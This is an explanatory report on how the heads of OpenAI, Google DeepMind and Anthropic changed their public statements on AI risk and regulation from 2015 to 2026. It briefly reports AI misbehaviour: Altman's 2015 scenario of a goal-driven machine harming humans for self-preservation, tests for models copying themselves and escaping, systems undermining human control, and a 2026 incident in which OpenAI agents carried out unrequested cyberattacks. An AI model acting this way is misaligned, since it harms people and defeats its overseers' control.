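# How AI lab leaders' statements on AI risk changed as their companies commercialized, 2015 to 2026

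## How did Sam Altman's statements on AI risk change between 2015 and 2025?

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their leaders have publicly warned for years about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. During the same years, the labs commercialized. Research groups that had relied on donations or a parent company's money began to sell products and raise very large investments. Their leaders' statements about the danger changed over this period, but they didn't move steadily from alarm to reassurance. In 2026, when the companies were larger than ever, several of the same leaders called for slower development.

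Sam Altman heads OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who used to direct research there, heads Anthropic. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive in a restructuring, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

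| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2015, as a nonprofit | 2010, as DeepMind | 2021, by former OpenAI staff |
| Main investor or owner | Microsoft, from 2019 | Google, since 2014 | Amazon and Google |
| First mass product | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bard, March 2023 (now Gemini) | Claude, March 2023 |
| Value or reach | $300 billion valuation, March 2025 | No valuation of its own; over 950 million monthly Gemini users, August 2026 | $61.5 billion valuation, March 2025 |

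Altman's statements are the easiest to compare over time because he explained his views on AI and government at length before OpenAI existed, just after ChatGPT made the company famous, and again two years later.

### The blog posts of early 2015

At the start of 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a California firm that funds and coaches start-ups. He published two posts on his personal blog, one on why people should fear machine intelligence and one on what governments should do about it. He opened the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, by writing that the development of "superhuman machine intelligence" (his term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, which later texts call superintelligence) was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People have quoted that sentence back to him ever since. He thought some other catastrophes were more certain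 to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, but that a virus would be unlikely to kill every human, whereas a superhuman machine could.

Altman argued that a machine indifferent to people could wipe them out while pursuing another goal. Developers give a program something to optimize, which he called a fitness function. Most goals could make use of resources that humans are using now, and a goal like self-preservation might be easier to achieve with no humans around. Programs also tend to reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, which Altman said he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. He compared this to hand-washing, which people do because they don't want bacteria in the way, not because they bear them ill will. He recommended *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument at length.

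Altman thought such a machine could be ten years away or a hundred, and he warned that self-improving software might look slow for a long time and then "go vertical". He wrote that humanity might not be able to survive its development. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but feel sure it was far off.

The second post was about regulation. Altman said he generally found technology over-regulated, but he made an exception where human survival was in question. He wanted the United States and every other government to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, in the American case through a new agency, because the government had lost the trust of the tech industry. He proposed five things:

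1. *Observation.* Regulators would look around the world for groups that were training such an intelligence or already getting significant help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how.
2. *Safeguards during development.* Past a certain checkpoint, the rules might demand computers with no network connection, human intervention at every round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code. Altman doubted that this would stop anything except accidents.
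3. *Operating rules for the first such machine.* It must do no direct or indirect harm to humanity, it should detect rival projects but take no action against them, and it should otherwise leave the world alone. He conceded that nobody knew how to build any of this.
4. *Money.* Groups that complied would get plenty of research funding, especially those working on safety.
5. *A longer-term plan* for living alongside such machines. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

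Altman also addressed an objection that would become central ten years later, that regulation would slow the United States down and let someone else develop superhuman AI first. He was not much worried, because he thought "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to cancel American companies' head start and density of talent. He did not mention China. He granted that superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but thought this outcome was "not the default case". At the end he thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic).

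Altman wrote these posts before he had an AI lab to promote or defend, but he was already an investor in technology companies, so they may not have been disinterested. In June 2015 he joked to an interviewer at a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported the remark for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. In the same interview Altman said that in Barack Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, some ten thousand times the size of the institute's own grant program. The joke shows that he saw no contradiction between expecting a catastrophe and expecting good business before it, not that he took the danger lightly. He held both views half a year before OpenAI opened.

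### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. By then OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm that capped what investors and employees could earn. Microsoft had invested in 2019 and 2021 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment that January. Altman told the senators that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough to get health insurance.

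In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation of AI "essential". He asked the government to consider requiring licenses or registration to develop or release models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He proposed that companies test their models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. A broad group of experts would keep the safety standards up to date, and governments would look at ways to extend licensing across borders.

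This regulator resembles the one Altman proposed in 2015, with more administrative detail, but the dangers in the statement are different. Altman discussed false answers, disinformation, cyberattacks, harm to children, privacy and jobs. He gave part of one sentence to capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security", and he did not mention extinction.

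Altman was more specific at the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if it were up to them, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors to check whether models met the standards. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold should be. Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, but that he would prefer to define the threshold by abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source developers would stay below it. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing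 for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work at human level, though definitions vary), not for what models could do in 2023.

Early in the questioning, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

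Altman took the opportunity to talk about jobs, though the post was clearly not about them. He said that AI would affect employment in ways that were hard to predict, and that he was optimistic about the jobs of the future. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks, not whole jobs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, was sitting next to Altman. Marcus said he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman then said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

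That second answer is closer to the 2015 post, though much vaguer, and Altman gave it only when Marcus, a fellow witness, pushed for it. It was vague partly because Blumenthal asked him an easier question than the one the quotation raised. Altman still held the idea. Later in the hearing, Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

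China was a minor topic that day. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said one was that the United States might slow its own industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Another was that smaller firms might be unable to handle rules that OpenAI could. He thought the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He also rejected a six-month pause in training more powerful models, which an open letter had called for that spring. He thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length, but he expected that labs would sometimes find something they did not understand and need to stop.

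### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified in the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users. That week OpenAI had announced a new plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn unlimited profits but writes a public mission into its charter. Altman told the committee that the new form would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed.

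Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman had given the Senate a range of 10 to 100 years. AGI is less advanced than the superhuman machine intelligence Altman discussed in his 2015 blog posts, but it is a step toward it. Although he now thought AGI was close, he gave its dangers only one short paragraph. He wrote that AGI would not reach its potential unless it was safe, and that its capabilities would create "new risk areas", which was why OpenAI had testers attack its models to find faults. His overall judgment was that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude".

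In 2015 Altman said a good outcome was "not the default case", and the obstacle he described was a machine with its own goals. In 2025 he expected a good outcome, on the main condition that an "American-led version of AI, built on democratic values" prevailed over an authoritarian one. The threat he asked senators to consider that year was an authoritarian country building AI, rather than the machine itself.

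His requests to government had also changed. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it", he wrote. He pointed to Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI data centers in the United States, which he had announced that January alongside President Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank. He offered to help other governments with their own data centers if they invested in Stargate. He did not mention licensing, an agency or audits.

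Altman broke most sharply with his 2023 position in an answer to Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong, in *Transcript* (2025), summarized this as a rejection of any duty on developers to vet their systems before release, which slightly overstates what Altman said. Cruz had asked, in loaded terms, about government approval, and Altman did not object to testing itself. Still, a license is a form of prior approval, and a licensing agency had been the first item on Altman's list in 2023. Altman did not tell Cruz that he opposed only the heavy-handed kind of approval and still favored a narrow license for the most powerful models.

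Elsewhere in the hearing Altman was milder about regulation, though never enthusiastic. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should be in proportion to risk. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that 50 sets of state rules would be "quite bad" and that he could accept a single federal framework with a light touch. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data center company CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

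Near the end of the hearing, Altman sounded somewhat more like he had in earlier years. Senator John Fetterman asked him about the singularity, the idea that AI might begin to improve itself beyond human understanding. Altman said that he felt small next to it, that these tools would be "capable of things that we can't quite wrap our heads around", and that people had to approach them "with humility and some caution".

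### The three positions side by side

| | 2015 posts | 2023 testimony | 2025 testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Human extinction, from a machine indifferent to people | Disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses; "significant harm to the world" | "New risk areas"; authoritarian AI; regulation that goes too far |
| Remedy asked of government | New agency, monitoring, compulsory safeguards, research money | Licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits | Energy, data centers and chips; one light federal framework |
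| Role of China | None; a general worry about foreign rivals, which he dismissed | One peril of over-regulation | Main rival, in a race where the US lead is "not a huge amount of time" |
| Commercial position of the speaker | Head of Y Combinator; no AI lab yet | Head of OpenAI, with a cap on its profits and Microsoft as investor | Head of OpenAI, with 500 million weekly users and a plan to drop the cap |

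The wording of Altman's two written testimonies changed in the same direction. The body of the 2023 text uses "risk" or "risks" ten times and "regulation", "regulations" or "regulatory" five times. The 2025 text uses "risk" once and "regulation" not at all. The difference is partly due to length, since the 2023 text is more than three times as long. At the 2023 rate, the 2025 text would mention risk about three times and regulation once or twice. These numbers are too small to do more than supplement a reading of the texts, but they agree with it, as does the use of "safety", which appears in four section headings in 2023 and nowhere in the 2025 testimony.

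Some of Altman's views stayed the same throughout this period. He believed that AI would transform human life, and he wanted American companies to lead. He also wanted light regulation, and had already asked in 2015 for rules with "minimal drag on innovation". He continued to support outside checks, including third-party code reviews in 2015, independent audits in 2023, and the external testers he called "a critical part" of OpenAI's process in 2025. The law would have required the checks he proposed in 2015 and 2023. In 2025, when Senator John Hickenlooper asked him about voluntary evaluations, Altman endorsed them as something OpenAI already did.

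The political setting also differed between the two hearings. In 2023 Joe Biden was president, Democrats controlled the Senate, and Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and must not fail again on AI. In 2025 Donald Trump was president and Republicans ran the committee. Cruz began by complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported paternalistic rules; Altman had asked for a licensing agency two years before. As Goldman noted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* (2025), lawmakers concentrated on safety and regulation at the first hearing and on outmaneuvering China at the second, and they hardly pressed Altman on his change of position. The senators' questions explain some of the contrast in his testimony, but they cannot explain all of it. Altman chose what to put in his written testimony, and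 when Cantwell proposed a modest role for government, he was the only one of the four witnesses who declined to call it necessary.

Altman gave his own reason for the change when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for the time being. He said no, some policy was good, but it was easy for policy to go too far, and "as I've learned more about how the world works ..." of that happening. He did not explain what he had learned, and none of the senators asked.

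## Did Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their message in the same way?

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei changed their messages in different ways, and neither moved from alarm to reassurance as Altman did. Hassabis described much the same dangers from 2023 to 2026, but in 2025 he co-signed Google's explanation for new AI principles that no longer ruled out weapons work. Amodei's warnings became stronger as Anthropic's revenue grew, but in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development whenever it could not make a model safe enough, even if no other company stopped.

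### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders worried about AI before they had much to sell. Shane Legg, who founded the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, according to press reports at the time. Google never published the names of the board's members. DeepMind later asked for more legal independence, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused. As far as outsiders can tell, Hassabis had influence over Google's AI policy but no veto.

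Hassabis gave his most prominent warnings in 2023, the year he took charge of Google's commercial AI. In January he told Time magazine that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put him in charge of the combined group. In May he, Legg, Altman and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In October he told the Guardian that the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change, and he suggested international bodies to study and oversee AI.

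The clearest retreat came on 4 February 2025, when Google dropped the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. It let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The list, set out by chief executive Sundar Pichai, included technologies "likely to cause overall harm" and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*.

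Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something nearly as pervasive as mobile phones, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks and whether the work followed widely accepted principles of international law. They did not mention that the old principles had ruled out weapons for seven years. Their reasons explain why Google might want to work with democratic governments, but not why that work had to include weapons.

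Kollewe's *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons* (2025) noted that the announcement came just before Alphabet reported lower-than-forecast earnings. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since a company is unlikely to change its ethics policy to soften one quarter's results. The longer-term incentive is clearer, because Google sells computing to governments, which buy a great deal of it. TechCentral's opinion column *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) complained that Hassabis had presented the change as inevitable progress.

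The principles belonged to Google, and Hassabis could not have repealed them alone. But he put his name to the decision, and his reputation for caution gave it credibility. In 2018 he had signed a public Future of Life Institute pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. It is not publicly known whether he argued against the 2025 change inside the company.

Google did not soften its position that day on the danger of AI escaping human control. In the same post, Hassabis and Manyika announced an update to the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for testing its most advanced models. The update addressed the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control".

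Hassabis also kept saying he would prefer a slower race. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of components such as memory chips were holding the industry back and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him there whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered, "I think so". He said he had always dreamed that the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. Robert Wright's newsletter printed the passage, and *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduced it.

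The condition in Chang's question matters because Hassabis did not offer to slow Google down by itself. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described him and Amodei as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but neither will do it alone. Three weeks later, Hassabis explained Google's business strategy in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026): "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." He may well sincerely want a slower race, but so far Google had not given up anything to bring one about.

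In July 2026 Hassabis made a more concrete proposal for a global watchdog, led by the United States, that would cover every frontier model regardless of its country of origin or whether it was openly released. The month before, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He also thought companies would value the prestige of the "frontier" label.

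### Amodei's warnings, 2023 to January 2026

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he has worked on the risks of AI since 2016. On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman, he testified before the same Senate subcommittee. Anthropic had released its second Claude model that month and was still small. Altman had been vague about his worst fears, but Amodei said that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps that keep most people from making biological weapons. He compared future models to cars and airplanes and said that developers should have to pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before releasing a model.

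Amodei's tone changed in October 2024 with "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay on the benefits of AI. He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He said he had written little about benefits before, partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own company. Anthropic was reportedly looking for new investors at the time, so readers had some reason to wonder whether the essay was promotional. But he did not withdraw his warnings, and he wrote that most people underestimated both the risks and the benefits.

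Anthropic's requests to government became more modest between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Amodei asked for compulsory tests. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. In 2025 the company backed weaker laws that would make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents.

Amodei was much less accommodating about China. In January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones, he published an essay calling for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. A year later in Davos, he compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Transformer reported. Altman had cited competition with China to argue for light regulation at home, while Amodei cited it to argue for a stricter rule, though one that fell mainly on chip sellers and Anthropic's Chinese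 competitors.

In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it", but he argued that the Gulf states had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without such money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building large data centers in the region, because that would give those governments control over part of AI's supply chain. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

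The distinction is real, because a shareholder without a vote cannot seize a data center. But in the message Amodei gave up a position he would have preferred to keep, because Anthropic would have lost its place in the race if it had held that position alone. Anthropic made much the same argument seven months later, when it rewrote its central safety promise.

By January 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly passed $9 billion, more than double the previous summer's figure, and investors were discussing a valuation of $350 billion. In Davos that month, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that a slower pace "would be better for the world", but said it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". The next week he published his longest warning, "The Adolescence of Technology", a roughly 20,000-word essay on how AI would "test who we are as a species".

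Amodei recalled that talk of AI doom had been fashionable in 2023 and that by 2025 political leaders were talking mostly about opportunity. He argued that this change in fashion had no effect on the technology, and that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. He discussed AI systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons, governments that use AI to entrench tyranny, and mass unemployment. He also listed AI companies, including his own, as a possible source of danger, and warned that the amount of money involved would make it hard for society to impose any restraint. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings.

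### The promise to pause

Four weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published document that sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. The original policy used levels modeled on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Once a model reached a certain capability, such as substantially helping someone cause a catastrophe, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's AI summit in 2023, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect.

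| Version | What Anthropic promised | What it would do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind | Loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels" | Possibly lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
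| 3.0, February 2026 | To keep its existing safeguards and publish regular risk reports and safety goals | Delay a highly capable model only if it had a clear lead, or if all close rivals had shown strong safety measures |

The wording of the first version comes from Anthropic (2023), and that of the second and third from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025 and 2026, respectively). The exceptions in the first two versions follow the summary in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. They point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had none. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it is far enough ahead. It still lists the measures it thinks the whole industry needs, but says it "cannot commit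 to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

1. *The tests were inconclusive.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
2. *The government was not going to help.* Washington had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level.
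3. *The next safeguards might be impossible for one company.* Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic added in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

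Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more candid about the timing. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he said that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect, and he did not think Anthropic should do that while others carried on. He also worried that the old rules were distorting the company's risk assessments. As Williams and Freund explain, a company that must pause once it declares a model dangerous has a reason to avoid declaring the model dangerous.

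This is a serious argument, but making it also means conceding much of what critics suspected. While the promise was easier to keep, it led Anthropic to build filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company switched on in May 2025. Anthropic gave up the promise when its leaders began to expect that keeping it might mean stopping.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic had allowed people to believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". He stressed that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that the policy had always included exceptions. One critic replied in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had used the image of the mast "on more than a dozen occasions" and had told the critic to hold the company to the policy. The critic argued that a promise is not a commitment if the company can change it at any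 time. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what.

Other critics were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong then asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

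Williams and Freund's view was rather negative at first but became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They valued the new risk reports, though these still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Their most pointed criticism was that if Anthropic believed one company could not solve the problem, it should be campaigning much harder for laws that bind every company.

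### The call for binding rules in June 2026

Amodei did so four months later, in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He said the evidence had changed, pointing mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed governments and banks. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps systems acting beyond human control not long after.

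Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers of models above a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified outside body, either a public agency or a licensed private firm, test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei added that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, and might then need stricter rules.

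This is close to the prior approval that Altman had told Senator Cruz a year earlier would be "disastrous." It is also close to what Amodei asked the Senate for in 2023, when he made the same comparison to cars and airplanes. In the 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic had settled on transparency in the intervening years because detailed rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. He did not mention that he had asked for compulsory tests before Anthropic settled on transparency.

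The proposal fits Anthropic's reasoning in February, since a law would hold its competitors to the same standard. But it would not restore everything the company had given up. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training a model if its safeguards fell behind, whereas in 2026 Amodei wanted to give the government power only over releases. A lab could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, where Anthropic expected the risk of sabotage by AI systems to appear first.

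## Why did the heads of the labs call for a slowdown in 2026?

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of AI agents had recently behaved in a way that alarmed him. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI lab, backed him the same day. By then, many of the labs' employees had been asking for a slowdown for weeks, and members of Congress were pressing for action. The leaders called their proposal "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

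### June and July

On 4 June Anthropic published the paper *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the paper warned that within two years AI systems might be able to design, train and improve their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It promised to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need, but did not say how. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies alone, should set the rules.

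In the same two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each released their most powerful model yet and filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) described both companies' papers on AI risk as calls for a global slowdown, which is too strong for OpenAI's. An IPO takes months to prepare, so the overlap is poor evidence that either company timed its warnings to suit its share sale. But the releases do show that neither company saw its warnings as a reason to hold back a new model.

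In July, lab leaders faced pressure from protesters and AI company employees. Demonstrators marched through San Francisco on 11 July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race" (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Signatories included Amodei, Meta executives and OpenAI researchers, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Altman, who was meeting officials in Washington that week, said he supported pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to press reports collected by The AI Daily Brief. Executives could easily support the letter because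 it asked for the ability to slow down later without requiring any company to slow down now.

### The events of 12 September

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly confirmed much of this and put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

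Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all replied that day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, the most guarded of the three, thought the essay pointed the right way but that "the details need working through".

Musk's support surprised people the most because he had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Hassabis had changed his position the least, since he had said in January that he would support a pause if every other lab agreed to one. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed that weekend, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the labs use, had spoken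 against a slowdown two days earlier.

The midterm elections were 51 days away. Lawmakers were asking the Speaker of the House to keep the chamber in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thought that publicly promising to slow down might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That motive could explain why the leaders all spoke on the same day, but it explains Amodei's views less well, since he had signed the employees' letter in July.

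### Amodei's argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He warned that, unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was an incident that summer in which a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but Amodei thought more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. He asked every lab to act as if the incident had been its own, and said Anthropic had seen similar but milder ones.

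The first reason has some outside support. That autumn, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic's invitation and relied on the company's data, but its estimate is still better evidence than a chief executive's impression.

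Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each lab would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has. They would check whether the lab kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.
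2. *Coordination among democracies.* Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky, so governments would have to help.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, while facing the problem of how to check that everyone complied.

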